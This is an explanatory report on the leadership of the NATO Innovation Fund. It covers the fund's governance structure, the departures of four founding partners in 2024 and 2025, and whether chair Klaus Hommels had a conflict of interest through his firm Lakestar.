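# Leadership of the NATO Innovation Fund: Klaus Hommels, the founding partners and the 2024 departures

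## What is the NATO Innovation Fund, and who controls its money?

The NATO Innovation Fund (NIF) is a venture capital fund of about €1.1 billion, paid for by 25 NATO governments. It buys shares in young technology companies whose products could serve the defence, security or resilience of those countries, and invests in other venture funds that do the same. NATO launched the fund in 2022 but does not run it, and the fund is legally separate from the alliance. It has its headquarters in Amsterdam, offices in London and Warsaw, and its legal home in Luxembourg.

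Dame Fiona Murray, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies innovation, chairs the board, and the investor Karl-Christian Agerup is vice chair. Ari Kristinn Jónsson, a former NASA researcher and university head, became president in April 2026 and runs the fund's operations but is not an investing partner. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Meet the team* lists four partners, the senior investors who choose what to back: Ulrich Quay, Erin Hallock, Sander Verbrugge and Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky. Only Schneider-Sikorsky remains of the five founding partners. In June 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) announced a fifth partner, Nur Özdemir, to lead its investing in other venture funds. Klaus Hommels chaired the board until September 2025, and Andrea Traversone was managing partner until September 2024.

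### How a venture fund works

Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies and hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on those that fail. Most of the money comes from outside investors, known as limited partners, who each promise a sum (their commitment) and hand it over in stages as the fund needs it. They leave the choice of companies to the fund's partners, who find startups, negotiate terms and often sit on the boards of the companies they back, called portfolio companies.

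When the fund sells its shares at a profit, its managers keep part of the gain, conventionally about a fifth, as carried interest. If limited partners put in €100 million and the shares eventually sold for €250 million, the managers would receive about €30 million of the €150 million profit, leaving fees aside. If the investments lose money, they receive no carried interest.

The NATO Innovation Fund (NIF) invests in startups both directly and through other venture funds. According to its web page *The only fund built for the Alliance*, it starts by investing €3 million to €15 million in a company and reserves money to invest again later. It looks for deep tech, meaning products built on new science or engineering, with both civilian and military uses. It invests early, between a company's first outside funding and Series B, a round raised when a company usually has a working product and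 wants to expand.

The fund's limited partners are states. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, reported in *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025) that their agreement with the fund has three goals: commercial returns, "capacity building" in countries with less developed startup scenes, and new capabilities for the alliance. Murray told Sifted that the fund would put particular emphasis on the third goal.

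The goals can conflict. The fund has committed to spreading its investments across its members, but the most profitable startup in a given year may well be in a country that already has plenty of investors. One anonymous person close to the fund told Sifted that "most countries are trying to force the NIF to invest in their country". The fund's spokeswoman, Amalia Kontesi, rejected any suggestion that board members or NATO improperly influence its investments, but did not mention the governments that supply the money. An anonymous limited partner said the experience was positive overall, but that defence ministries and state investment funds had to work at aligning their interests.

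### From the Brussels summit to 25 members

At the Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders decided to create the NATO Innovation Fund and an accelerator called DIANA before their next summit, according to a briefing note by the Government of Lithuania. Every member would take part in DIANA, but joining the fund would be optional. DIANA is a NATO body that gives startups grants and access to test sites, while the fund buys shares.

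Seventeen defence ministers signed a declaration of intent on 22 October 2021, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania becomes co-founder of NATO's EUR 1 b innovation fund* (2021). At the Madrid summit the following June, 22 governments declared in the *Letter of Commitment Concerning the NATO Innovation Fund* (2022) that they intended to become limited partners, subject to domestic approval. They agreed to name by October the body that would sign for each country. They also agreed that creating the fund would cost NATO's common budgets nothing, so an ally that stayed out would not pay for it indirectly.

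The partnership was legally formed on 28 July 2023. A few days later, the fund announced that it had closed at €1 billion, meaning that investors had formally committed that amount.

By then there were 23 limited partners, because Finland had joined both NATO and the fund that year, and NATO included Finland in the list it published at the closing. Sweden became the 24th in April 2024, after it joined the alliance, and Canada became the 25th in November 2026. The figures 22, 23, 24 and 25 are therefore all correct for their dates, but writers sometimes apply a later number to an earlier event, as Sifted did in 2025 when it said 24 nations had backed the fund from the outset.

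Canada took more than three years to join the fund. Its government said in 2023 that it intended to join, and in April 2024 it set aside C$107 million over 20 years. A year later, *Canada still outside US$1B NATO innovation fund* (Snyder, 2025), an article on the Canadian news site The Logic, reported that the country had still not joined. The delay kept Canadian companies from receiving direct investment, because the fund invests directly only in companies from participating countries. Glenn Cowan, a Canadian defence investor, told Snyder that one of his companies, which makes breathing masks for soldiers and first responders, had sought NATO money but failed to get it because Canada was not a limited partner.

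Negotiations opened after the Ankara summit in July 2026, and Canada joined the fund on 21 November. Its commitment of €64.59 million takes the fund's total past €1.1 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada will hold the stake, about 6 per cent of the fund. Tucker (2026), in *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US*, presented the move as a reaction to dwindling American cooperation. That may help explain the timing, but Canada's promise to join dates from 2023, before Donald Trump returned to office.

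Canada is the first member from North America (Department of National Defence, *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund*, 2026). The United States has never joined and pays for defence technology through its own bodies, such as the research agency DARPA. France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia are not members either. The fund cannot invest directly in startups in these seven countries, but some of its money could reach them through the venture funds it backs, which must place at least 70 per cent of their investments, by value, in participating countries.

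### Three legal entities and one set of supervisors

The NATO Innovation Fund is a special limited partnership under Luxembourg law, authorised and supervised by the country's financial regulator, according to its *Article 8 SFDR website sustainability-related disclosures* (2026). The partnership can contain several separate sub-funds, and the limited partners have so far committed money to the first, Sub-Fund 1. A Luxembourg company is the general partner, which is legally responsible for running the partnership. A Dutch company, NIF Investment Manager B.V., manages the investments.

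The three roles of general partner, fund manager and limited partners are conventional, and also appear in an industry template, the *Amended and Restated Agreement of Limited Partnership* (2019). Unusually, a Dutch foundation oversees the rest of the arrangement. In the 2022 letter, the governments called the foundation an "orphan holding vehicle". A foundation has no shareholders, so no government or partner owns the business that manages the money, and it matters a great deal who the foundation's directors are.

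For at least the first two years, the same three people supervised the Luxembourg fund, the Dutch management company and the foundation. Sifted identified them as Hommels, Murray and Roberto Cingolani, chief executive of the Italian defence company Leonardo. The foundation could therefore hardly act as an independent check on the management company, so outside scrutiny had to come from the regulator and the limited partners.

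The limited partners looked at the structure in 2024. Two anonymous sources told Sifted that the review was routine but that there were concerns about the set-up. Murray said no formal investigation took place. She described "robust discussions" about how the board had carried out the governments' design and how the two sides should share information.

The fund is due to run for 15 years, while ten is common in venture capital. Its managers justify the longer term by saying that the technologies take seven to ten years to develop and that military purchasing is even slower.

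### Who appoints a partner, and who approves a deal

The fund's board chooses and appoints new partners, and the limited partners approve the appointments, the fund told Sifted. The process was similar for the first partners in 2023. The governments committed their money, filled the board, and then voted on the people who would invest. Under the 2022 letter, a committee with one representative from each participating country had to approve the directors and senior managers selected by search firms. One person familiar with the structure told Sifted that hiring the partners this way was "hard", given the needs of the different ministries and the time it took to get every nation to agree.

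Those representatives have very different jobs. Murray estimates that about half of the limited partners are defence ministries, and the others include state-backed investors such as Tesi in Finland and SmartCap in Estonia. When the board appointed Jónsson president, the fund's announcement included endorsements from Italy's representative, a navy captain, and Finland's, an investment director at Tesi (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). The investment director has probably read many venture fund agreements, but the captain may not have.

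If the new partner finds a promising startup, the investment team examines it with the head of sustainability, who checks, among other things, whether it fits the fund's rules on responsible use. The team records its case in a memo, and the investment committee decides whether to invest. If the head of sustainability concludes, with the fund's lawyers and compliance staff, that a breach of the rules is unavoidable, the matter goes to an audit committee and a risk committee, which consult the investment committee on what to do.

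Governments do not vote on individual investments. Murray, then the fund's vice chair, told Sifted that the partners decide independently of the board, and that the board has no part in the investment committee. This is the fund's description of itself, but it is consistent with NATO (2023), which announced when the board was complete that the directors would "play a supervisory and advisory role" and see that the investment strategy was carried out. The directors still have considerable indirect power over investments because they choose the people who make them.

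In an ordinary venture firm, a few investors who know and trust each other set up the firm, own it, and then look for limited partners. They choose any later partners themselves. An outside investor who dislikes the team can decline to commit money but has no say in hiring. At the NIF, governments committed the money first and the team was hired last. The partners own no stake in the fund, although Sifted understood that they do receive carried interest. A person close to the fund called this "uncomfortable for partners coming from VC". The arrangement is easy to justify, since governments spending public money could hardly let a handful of private investors own the fund and appoint their own successors. But it also means that partners who fall out with the board, or with each other, have no ownership stake to protect their position.

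### The first board and Klaus Hommels

The participating governments appointed nine directors in the spring of 2023, for a term running to 2028. Hommels, Murray and Cingolani came first, in March. Cingolani was then best known as a physicist and former Italian minister. Six more followed on 27 April:

- Karl-Christian Agerup, a partner at the investment firm Antler and co-founder of another, Northzone
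- Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands, the Dutch government's technology envoy
- Ebru Dorman, a Turkish investor in startups
- Ari Kristinn Jónsson, now the fund's president
- Kusti Salm, the top civil servant at Estonia's defence ministry
- Raj Shah, founder of the American venture firm Shield Capital and a former head of the Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology

Seven of the nine are still directors. Hommels and Jónsson are the exceptions.

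Hommels was already one of Europe's best-known technology investors when he became the fund's chair. He founded and chairs Lakestar, a Zurich-based venture firm with about €2 billion under management, and according to the biography NATO published, he invested in Spotify, Klarna, Revolut and Airbnb. He also chaired Invest Europe, the trade association for private equity and venture capital. The search firm Egon Zehnder helped the governments and NATO staff find directors, but Sifted understood that NATO proposed Hommels and the limited partners approved him. He kept his position at Lakestar while he chaired the fund, which later drew criticism.

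Hommels based his public case for the fund on "digital and technology sovereignty". In a statement that the NATO Innovation Fund (2023) published on his appointment, he argued that the need for such sovereignty grows as technology enters more parts of life. Hommels and Murray (2024) expanded on this argument in *Venture capital could be NATO’s ultimate weapon. Here’s why*. They began with the use of commercial drones, satellite links and software in the war in Ukraine. They reasoned that if armies now depend on products that private companies develop first, it matters who finances those companies. They argued that Western investment in European startups leaves hostile states less room to buy influence over them.

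Sovereignty in this sense allowed each country, and Europe as a whole, to rely on allies for some technology. Hommels and Murray wanted closer cooperation with the United States, and they argued that allies spend less when they adopt each other's technology than when they develop national versions. Their evidence that Europe could contribute its share was weaker. They cited growth of 22.4 per cent in deep tech investment across the fund's member countries between 2018 and 2022, but this does not show that armies were buying the resulting technology.

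## Who left the fund in 2024 and 2025, and why?

Four of the five founding partners left the NATO Innovation Fund between July 2024 and August 2025. Thorsten Claus left first, reportedly after disagreements with the managing partner, Andrea Traversone. Traversone left two months later for reasons that remain unclear. Chris O'Connor and Kelly Chen followed in the summer of 2025. Chen has confirmed that she chose to leave and wanted to start a venture. The other explanations come mostly from anonymous sources, and several concern how governments designed the fund.

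### The five founding partners

In July 2023 NATO announced the five people who would invest the governments' money. They came from different firms in Britain and the United States.

Traversone had spent 25 years at Amadeus Capital Partners, a British venture firm, where he rose from associate to managing partner. At the NATO fund he built a staff of 30, opened its three offices, and oversaw relations with the limited partners, according to *Andrea Traversone*, a biography on the website of P2i, a company he advises. He also carried out four of the fund's first ten direct investments.

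Claus ran the fund of funds, which invests in other venture funds. He had to find venture managers across NATO countries, including countries with few of them. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Thorsten Claus* says he was previously a partner at Northgate Capital, where he assessed more than 700 fund managers a year. *Nato appoints investment team to manage €1bn defence tech fund* (Wanat, 2023) names his former employer as Thinkstorm Ventures, a San Francisco family office (a firm that invests a wealthy family's money). He may well have worked at both.

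Chen had been a partner at DCVC, a deep tech investor in San Francisco, and joined the boards of several startups that the NATO fund backed. O'Connor had been a partner and chief operating officer at Harpoon Ventures, an American investor in dual-use technology. He had served in the US Air Force, and Sifted described him as the only one of the five with a military background.

Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky, the one who stayed, had founded Beast Ventures, which made very early investments in European deep tech. According to Navy Leaders' *Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky*, he works between London and Warsaw, covers Central and Eastern Europe, and leads the fund's efforts to build up weaker startup scenes.

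All five were still in place on 22 May 2024, when the NATO Innovation Fund (2024) introduced the wider team that had joined them. Claus left that July.

### Four departures in fourteen months

| Partner | Left the fund | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Thorsten Claus | July 2024 | Unspecified "new professional endeavors" |
| Andrea Traversone | September 2024 | Managing partner at Jolt Capital from September 2025 |
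| Chris O'Connor | June 2025 | Hedosophia, a venture firm, according to unnamed sources |
| Kelly Chen | End of August 2025 | A venture of her own |

Sifted's *€1bn Nato Innovation Fund’s founding and managing partners depart* (2024) revealed the first two departures in November 2024. The reporters took the dates from LinkedIn and could not reach either man. Amalia Kontesi, the fund's spokeswoman, confirmed that both had left. She said Traversone, the managing partner, had gone "to pursue other opportunities" and that the fund had "nothing to report" about replacing him. By then the fund had been without a managing partner for about two months.

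Claus said a little more on his personal website. He called leaving a "challenging choice" that "felt imperative at this time", and referred to "various complex factors" and his personal values. His wording fits a falling-out better than a routine change of job, but he did not name anyone or describe a dispute. In its longer investigation of June 2025, Sifted said it understood that he had left because of disagreements with Traversone.

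No one has said publicly what the two men disagreed about. They may have disagreed about how to divide the fund's money between startups and other venture funds, which would have determined how much Claus had to invest. A source with direct knowledge of the fund told Sifted that the partners and board had struggled to settle this division, which technologies to concentrate on, and when to do deals. But the source described a problem between the partners and the board, and did not connect it to either man's departure.

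The reported disagreement with Claus does not explain why Traversone left, since Claus's exit two months earlier should have eased any difficulty between them. Traversone's appointment at Jolt Capital came a year after he left, so he probably did not leave for that job, although contracts sometimes prevent senior investors from joining a rival immediately. As managing partner, he would have been the person most affected by any dispute with the board over strategy. That is a plausible reason for leaving, but nobody has confirmed it.

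The evidence on why Chen left is much better. *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two* (Sraders and Pratty, 2025) reported the fund's statement that she was stepping down to start a venture. Chen confirmed to Heim (2025), in *Amid increased momentum for defense, the NATO Innovation Fund refreshes its investment team*, that the decision was hers. This does not rule out frustration with the fund, but no source has reported any in her case.

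Heim wrote that O'Connor had left with similar plans. Two months later, *Hedosophia recruits ex-NATO Innovation Fund partner, mulls new defence fund* (Sraders and Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) reported that he had joined a venture firm instead. He may have changed his mind, or his "venture" may always have been a new investment fund.

In either case he left at a good time to find work. Defence and resilience companies had recently attracted a record 10 per cent of venture funding in Europe, according to Heim. Few European investors had experience in the field, so two years at the NATO fund must have looked valuable to any firm that wanted to enter it. The boom probably explains the 2025 departures better than those of 2024, when many European investors were still debating whether to back weapons companies.

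### The conditions they all worked under

Other explanations concern how the partners were chosen. A person close to the fund suggested to Sifted that the partners lacked synergy because the board had picked them and they had not chosen one another. Michael Jackson, a Paris-based defence investor, compared the process to "building a boy band". Heim reported that observers often cited the selection process as a reason the first team did not work well together.

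The partners had no ownership stake, and any carried interest was probably years away, so they also had less reason to stay through a difficult period than investors who own part of their firm.

Some governments also reportedly pressed the fund to invest in their own countries. The source with direct knowledge told Sifted that everyone outside the fund wanted to use the NATO name for their own purposes and thought they could "carve out their little fiefdom". The source considered this incompatible with a venture firm that plans 15 years ahead. One limited partner said, more mildly, that the countries were trying to work out what was best for the fund. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since a ministry can sincerely believe that investing in its own country is best for the fund.

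Claus and Traversone left in the same year that the limited partners reviewed the fund's structure, but neither the anonymous sources who described the review nor Fiona Murray, then vice chair, said that it led anyone to leave.

All five partners worked under these conditions, including Schneider-Sikorsky, who stayed. The conditions may help explain the high turnover, but they cannot explain why Claus left in July 2024 and O'Connor eleven months later. Claus's reported personal disagreement and Chen's and O'Connor's new plans are more specific explanations for their departures. The unsettled strategy seems most likely to have mattered in Traversone's case, because he led the team that had to carry it out.

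Murray told Sifted that the fund had hired its original team "quite quickly", and that bringing together five people who had never worked with each other was "a very, very challenging thing to do". She said some of them may have decided they did not want the job after all, and others may not have got along. She considered the turnover normal for a startup.

The dates support her on the speed of hiring. The governments completed the board on 27 April 2023 and NATO had announced the partners by 10 July, less than eleven weeks later, although the search may have begun before the whole board was in place. But her explanation also supports much of what the critics say, because if the trouble was that five strangers had to work together, the process that selected them was part of the cause.

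The comparison with a startup is less convincing. A young company can lose several managers and still have its product, while a venture fund depends on its partners' judgement and their relationships with the companies they back. Many fund agreements let investors suspend new investments when certain partners leave. O'Connor had been on the board of ARX Robotics, a German maker of unmanned ground vehicles, and its chief executive, Marc Wietfeld, had found him "very helpful". Schneider-Sikorsky took his seat. The companies with Chen on their boards also had to adjust to a new director.

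Wietfeld was forgiving, describing the fund as a pilot, the first of its kind in Europe, that still needed to work out who the right people were. He runs a company that the fund backs, so he has reason to be generous, but he had also seen the change of partners up close. Jackson also thought the problems could be fixed, though he warned that a fund "in such disarray" sent bad signals to the rest of the market.

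The fund kept investing despite the turnover. By July 2025 it had backed 12 startups and seven venture funds, according to Heim. Some observers wanted it to move faster, but Kontesi said it was on course to meet its goals for the year.

### A dispute over pay

One of the four who left later pursued legal action over pay. Dharampal-Hornby and Lewin (2025), in *NATO Innovation Fund chair Fiona Murray*, mentioned the case in December 2025 while introducing a podcast interview in which Lewin and Murray discussed the fund's controversies. They did not name the former partner, the court or the sum involved. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026.

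The case is weak evidence about why anyone left. A dispute over pay can cause someone to leave, but it can equally begin afterwards, over a bonus, a notice period or a share of future profits. It would be unfair to link the dispute to any of the four, or to assume that the claim was justified, without knowing what it was about.

### The new partners

The fund announced its first replacements on 25 July 2025, together with Chen's departure, and has continued to hire since:

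- **Ulrich Quay**, a partner since 2025, founded BMW i Ventures, the German carmaker's €500 million venture fund, and later managed BMW's corporate investments.
- **Sander Verbrugge**, who joined with Quay, has a doctorate in molecular biophysics. He worked at the chipmaker NXP and was then a partner at Innovation Industries, a Dutch deep tech investor.
- **Erin Hallock**, whose appointment the fund announced in November 2025, was a managing partner at bp Ventures, the oil company's investment arm.
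- **Ari Kristinn Jónsson**, president since April 2026, has a doctorate from Stanford in artificial intelligence and ran Videntifier, an Icelandic image-recognition company.
- **Nur Özdemir**, whose appointment the fund announced in June 2026, worked at the European Investment Fund and the European Investment Bank, two public institutions of the European Union.

In its statement on Quay and Verbrugge, the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) stressed their experience in getting new technology into industrial use. It gave a similar reason for choosing Hallock. In *NATO's NIF Names Erin Hallock Its Newest Partner*, Lunden (2025) reported that she would concentrate on startups whose technology helps industry to develop. The fund chose people with industrial backgrounds after what Murray called a "sharpening" of its vision towards technology that NATO countries can buy and use.

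Özdemir leads the fund-of-funds investing that Claus once ran, and the fund announced her appointment 23 months after he left. According to *NATO Innovation Fund appoints Nur Özdemir as its newest partner* (Lunden, 2026), a fifth of the fund's money goes into other venture funds and the rest directly into startups. This settles at least one of the questions that reportedly divided the first partners and the board.

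The fund kept the same appointment procedure, but this time it sensibly gave Quay, Verbrugge and Schneider-Sikorsky a chance to find out whether they could work together before they had to choose investments. Kontesi told Heim that the three met during recruitment and spent time together afterwards.

The four new partners may also find the lack of ownership easier to accept. Quay and Hallock invested for large companies and Özdemir for public institutions, where investors do not normally expect to own the business. Only Verbrugge came directly from an independent venture firm. The fund has not said that it considered this when recruiting, and all four have been there too briefly to show whether it makes a difference.

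### From a managing partner to a president

The fund has never replaced Traversone as managing partner. Sifted reported in June 2025 that the fund did not intend to, and a month later a person familiar with the fund told Heim that three equal partners would run the investment side "for the foreseeable future". The partners have remained equal, but less than four months later the fund announced Hallock as a partner, and with Özdemir it now has five, as it did at the start.

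It also created the post of president. *NATO Innovation Fund appoints a president, Ari Kristinn Jónsson* (Lunden, 2026) described the role as entirely new. Jónsson's main task is to help the companies the fund has backed find customers, and to help the partners understand what armed forces need. He told Lunden that the fund now had to help "our companies deploy and get contracts". A separate team under John Ridge, the fund's chief adoption officer, was already helping startups deal with defence ministries.

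Jónsson has taken over some of Traversone's work. He oversees day-to-day operations, which for Traversone had meant hiring staff and opening offices, and he represents the fund in the countries that pay for it. Traversone also led the investment team and made investments. Jónsson does neither, so although his title of president sounds more senior, he has less power over where the money goes.

When the NATO Innovation Fund announced Jónsson's appointment as president, it did not say whether the partners would report to him. This could matter if they disagree about strategy again. A managing partner would normally try to settle such a disagreement, but none of the current partners leads the others. A dispute they cannot resolve would presumably go to the board, which selected all of them and on which Jónsson served until he became president.

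## Did Klaus Hommels have a conflict of interest?

Hommels had a conflict of interest in the sense that his private interests could have affected how he carried out his duty to the NATO Innovation Fund. While he chaired the fund, his venture firm, Lakestar, invested in some of the same companies and began raising a defence fund. No public evidence shows that he influenced an investment or misused confidential information. The NATO Innovation Fund says it managed any conflict, but it does not appear to have published the rules it relied on.

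A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. The conflict is actual if someone has to carry out a duty while holding a private interest that conflicts with that duty, as when a director votes on a payment to their own company. It is potential if that could happen but hasn't yet, and perceived if a reasonable outsider would suspect it, rightly or wrongly. Recusal, where the person withdraws from a decision, can keep a potential conflict from becoming an actual one. It does less to reduce a perceived conflict, because outsiders usually can't see whether the person withdrew.

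### Who invested first

In 2025, the investigative outlet Follow the Money described the overlap between the fund's investments and Lakestar's, according to Sifted, which published its own investigation that June. Both articles concerned Isar Aerospace, a German rocket maker, and ARX Robotics, which makes ground robots. The overlap is not in dispute, since the fund and Lakestar each list both companies in their portfolios.

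The possible conflict depends on which investor came first. If Lakestar did, the NATO fund's money could have raised the value of shares that Lakestar already held. If the NATO fund did, Hommels might have learned something useful about the company through his public role before Lakestar invested.

Lakestar invested in Isar more than three years before the NATO Innovation Fund did. It led a €75 million round in December 2020, six months before NATO leaders agreed to create the fund, according to its lawyers at Clifford Chance (2020). The fund first invested in mid-2024, while Hommels was its chair, when Isar added €65 million to a later round. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Isar Aerospace’s €65 Million Series C Extension Fundraising* (2024) lists Lakestar among the existing investors that also took part. Lakestar and the fund both invested again in June 2026, according to the fund,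 but Hommels was no longer chair by then.

It is unclear whether Lakestar or the NATO fund invested in ARX first. The fund led the company's €9 million seed round in mid-2024 with Discovery Ventures and Project A Ventures, and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on ARX Robotics’ Series Seed* (2024) does not mention Lakestar. Omnes Capital's *ARX Robotics Raises €31M Series A to Strengthen Europe’s Defence Autonomy*, on the April 2025 round, and EU Startups' *German DefenseTech ARX Robotics reinforces Europe’s battlefield edge with €42 million* (2025), on its extension that July, do not mention it either. Yet Sifted was already describing Lakestar as an investor in June 2025. Lakestar may have bought a small, unannounced stake in one of these rounds, or bought shares from an earlier investor. If Lakestar invested after the fund, the fund's first investment cannot have been meant to raise the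 value of a Lakestar stake.

Lakestar and the NATO Innovation Fund now have more than two companies in common. Lakestar (2026) named 20 defence and dual-use companies in its portfolio, and five of them also appear in the fund's *Backing the capabilities that secure our future*.

| Company | The fund invested | Lakestar invested | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | Mid-2024 | By December 2020 | Lakestar |
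| ARX Robotics | Mid-2024 | By June 2025 | Unclear |
| Tekever | By September 2025 | By July 2026 | Unclear |
| Kraken | By September 2025 | By July 2026 | Unclear |
| TYTAN | April 2026 | Before April 2026 | Lakestar |

The fund backed Tekever and Kraken while Hommels was chair. *Klaus Hommels Steps Down As Chair of NIF* (Lunden, 2025) mentioned both as portfolio companies on the day he left.

The governments wanted some overlap. They created the fund partly to draw private money into defence, and the fund advertises €1.52 billion of co-investment on its portfolio page. Lakestar has been investing in defence since 2017, so it would have been odd if it and the fund had never backed the same company.

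### Influence over investments

Lakestar could gain if the NATO fund invested in a startup that Lakestar already partly owned. Suppose Lakestar owns 10 per cent of a startup that investors last valued at €50 million, so its stake is worth €5 million on paper. The NATO fund then invests €20 million at a valuation of €100 million before the new money, which makes the company worth €120 million. Lakestar's share falls to 8.33 per cent because the company issues new shares to the fund, but its stake is now worth €10 million on paper, twice as much as before, though Lakestar has invested no more money.

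The gain comes entirely from the price. If the fund had invested only €10 million at the same valuation, Lakestar's stake would still be worth €10 million (9.09 per cent of €110 million). An investment of €10 million is also closer to the fund's practice, since its first investments do not normally exceed €15 million. A chair in this position would therefore gain most from a high valuation, while the fund he chaired would want a low one. The incentive is weaker if the existing shareholder buys new shares in the same round, as Lakestar did at Isar in 2024, because it then pays the higher price too.

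Lakestar would have to sell its shares to turn a paper gain into cash, and its managers would normally keep only about €1 million of a €5 million gain. But a venture firm can use paper gains much sooner, when it raises money from investors. When Lakestar announced its new defence fund in July 2026, it cited "strong valuation uplifts" among the defence companies it had already backed.

So Hommels had an incentive, but there is no evidence that he acted on it. Neither Sifted nor Lunden described an investment that he proposed, blocked or helped to price. When the NATO Innovation Fund announced its first investments in June 2024, including ARX, he congratulated the investment team on "reaching this significant milestone". That is consistent with the team having chosen them, though any chair would probably have written something similar.

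### Confidential information

The fund learns things about startups that would be useful to another investor in the same field. It prefers to lead rounds and to have "board involvement", according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Connect with us*, and an investor with a board seat sees a company's accounts, sales prospects and need for cash. The fund also receives presentations from startups that it never backs.

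How much of this information reached Hommels is not public. Murray told Sifted that the limited partners discuss the portfolio's performance at their meetings, and Hommels, as chair, presumably knew at least as much. Sifted did not report that he had passed anything to Lakestar.

Hommels advised at least one of the shared companies. Marc Wietfeld, the chief executive of ARX, told Sifted that he asked Hommels for advice on "mainly VC-related and policy-related things", although not explicitly in Hommels's role at the fund. This sounds like the ordinary advice that founders often seek from their investors, but Hommels would have found it difficult to ignore what he knew from one job while giving advice in the other.

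### Competition, and Lakestar's defence fund

Hommels started raising money for a defence fund while he was still chair. *Lakestar Seeks to Raise a $300 Million European Defense Fund* (Bloomberg Law, 6 June 2025) reported that he was aiming for $250 million to $300 million. Anonymous sources said that early talks had begun in 2024 and that formal fundraising had started in the previous few weeks.

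Bloomberg published its report nearly four months before Hommels left the chair, but later accounts obscure this order. When the fund closed at $300 million in July 2026, Hommels presented it as fulfilling a commitment he had made the previous October, after leaving the chair. *Lakestar closes $300M defence fund and warns Europe off US tech reliance* (Sawers, 2026) also placed Bloomberg's report after October.

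The person close to the NATO fund who spoke to Sifted called his appointment "a mistake". They said that Hommels had launched "a competitive fund", that it was hiring at the same time as the NATO fund, and that his making similar investments was "totally unacceptable". The competition for staff is a serious concern and comes closer to an actual conflict than the shared companies do, because Hommels, as chair, was helping to recruit defence investors for the NATO fund while his own firm was reportedly recruiting them too. But the source named no candidate whom the NATO fund had lost, and none of the four departed founding partners is reported to have joined Lakestar.

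There is less evidence that the fund and Lakestar competed for deals. Investors can compete because a startup sells a limited number of shares in a round, and one that wants to lead may have to keep another out. But the fund and Lakestar have invested in some of the same rounds, and nobody has publicly identified a deal that one took from the other.

Sifted also understood that Lakestar had been "touting" Hommels's position as chair to potential investors in its defence fund. Lakestar declined to comment on what it called market rumours. This is the most troubling of the allegations, because it would mean that a private firm was profiting from a public title, and neither Lakestar nor the fund has specifically denied it. But it rests on one outlet's unnamed sources, and much depends on the wording of the pitch, which Sifted did not quote. Mentioning the post in a biography would be unremarkable,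 since it was public knowledge, but suggesting that it gave Lakestar better access to companies or governments would be much worse.

Lakestar believes that connections of this kind are valuable. Its defence fund has an advisory board that includes former heads of the British and German armed forces and Mike Pompeo, a former US secretary of state. The firm says these advisers provide "access, judgment, and credibility that capital alone cannot buy".

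Hommels's position as chair cannot explain all of the fundraising, because some of the money came after he had left. *BAE Systems puts €50M into Europe's defence-tech startups* (Dina, 2026) reports that BAE Systems, the British defence company, committed €25 million to two funds in June 2026, one run by Lakestar and the other by the Polish firm Expeditions. Sawers gives the figure as €25 million for each fund.

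### The fund's replies

Murray told Sifted that she and the whole board were "very comfortable" that they had managed both actual and perceived conflicts. She says the partners decide on investments without the board. If so, that removes most of the concern about individual deals, though partners might still hesitate to bargain hard over a company in which they know their chair has an interest. It does not address the concerns about recruitment or about how Lakestar used Hommels's title.

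Kontesi called suggestions of undue influence "categorically and demonstrably false", and said that where directors had to provide oversight, compliance policies "effectively manage any actual or potential conflicts of interest". Lunden reported that the fund regularly answers such questions by citing a "strict charter", under which people with a possible interest in a deal are recused from the decision.

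Rules like these could also protect confidential information, if they also keep the papers from a recused director. But the fund does not appear to have published the charter, so outsiders cannot check what it covers or when Hommels recused himself. The fund stresses on its website that it makes its own investment decisions and operates independently of NATO, but this does not address whether it is independent of its chair's firm.

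It is also unclear how the two replies fit together. If directors take no part in investment decisions, a chair has no such decisions to recuse himself from. The recusals may apply mainly to partners and staff, or to the board's supervision of companies the fund has already invested in. The fund could clear this up by publishing the rules and listing when it applied them to Hommels.

The governments knew about Lakestar when they appointed Hommels. An anonymous limited partner told Sifted that "of course, there were questions" about his position as an investor, but that Hommels and the NATO officials who recruited him had answered them satisfactorily. His role at Lakestar was also public, and Wanat (2023) reported the appointment under the headline *Lakestar founder picked to chair the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund*. In its notice of his appointment, the fund promised that Lakestar's "investment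 approach and sector theses" would not change.

This is a good answer to claims that Hommels hid his interests or that the overlap at Isar should have surprised the governments, but a poor one to concerns about the defence fund, because the questions came in 2023 and the earliest reported talks about that fund took place in 2024. Hommels may have told the governments about his plans later, but neither side has said so publicly.

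The last reply came from someone outside the fund, who told Sifted that investors who want to back a European rocket maker have few to choose from. Lakestar and the NATO fund would therefore probably both have chosen Isar independently. The argument is less convincing for drones, since the NATO fund alone backs several drone makers. A lack of alternatives also explains only why both investors backed the same company, not what a chair with a stake in it should be allowed to see or do.

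Board members Karl-Christian Agerup and Raj Shah were also active investors, but Sifted raised no concern about either of them. Experience in venture investing has often been "a double-edged sword", as Lunden put it, and governments that want directors with that experience will always need rules for those who are still investing.

### From Venice to the advisory council

Sifted published its investigation a week before the limited partners were due to hold a regular meeting in Venice. Governance was on the agenda, and several sources expected Hommels to leave or be pushed out. Neither the fund nor the governments appear to have published an account of the meeting. On 25 July the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) announced changes to its investment team, but Hommels remained chair. At the time, Sifted was still reporting that the concerns about conflicts were largely about him, in an article that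 BeBeez republished.

Hommels stepped down as chair on 29 September 2025, although the first directors' terms ran to 2028. Murray replaced him, Agerup became vice chair, and Hommels took charge of a new Geopolitical and Strategic Advisory Council. The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) presented the changes as a response to Europe's difficulty in producing enough military equipment and did not mention conflicts of interest. Murray thanked Hommels for his "incredible work". Hommels called the council a "natural prolongation" of the project at the conference where the fund announced the change.

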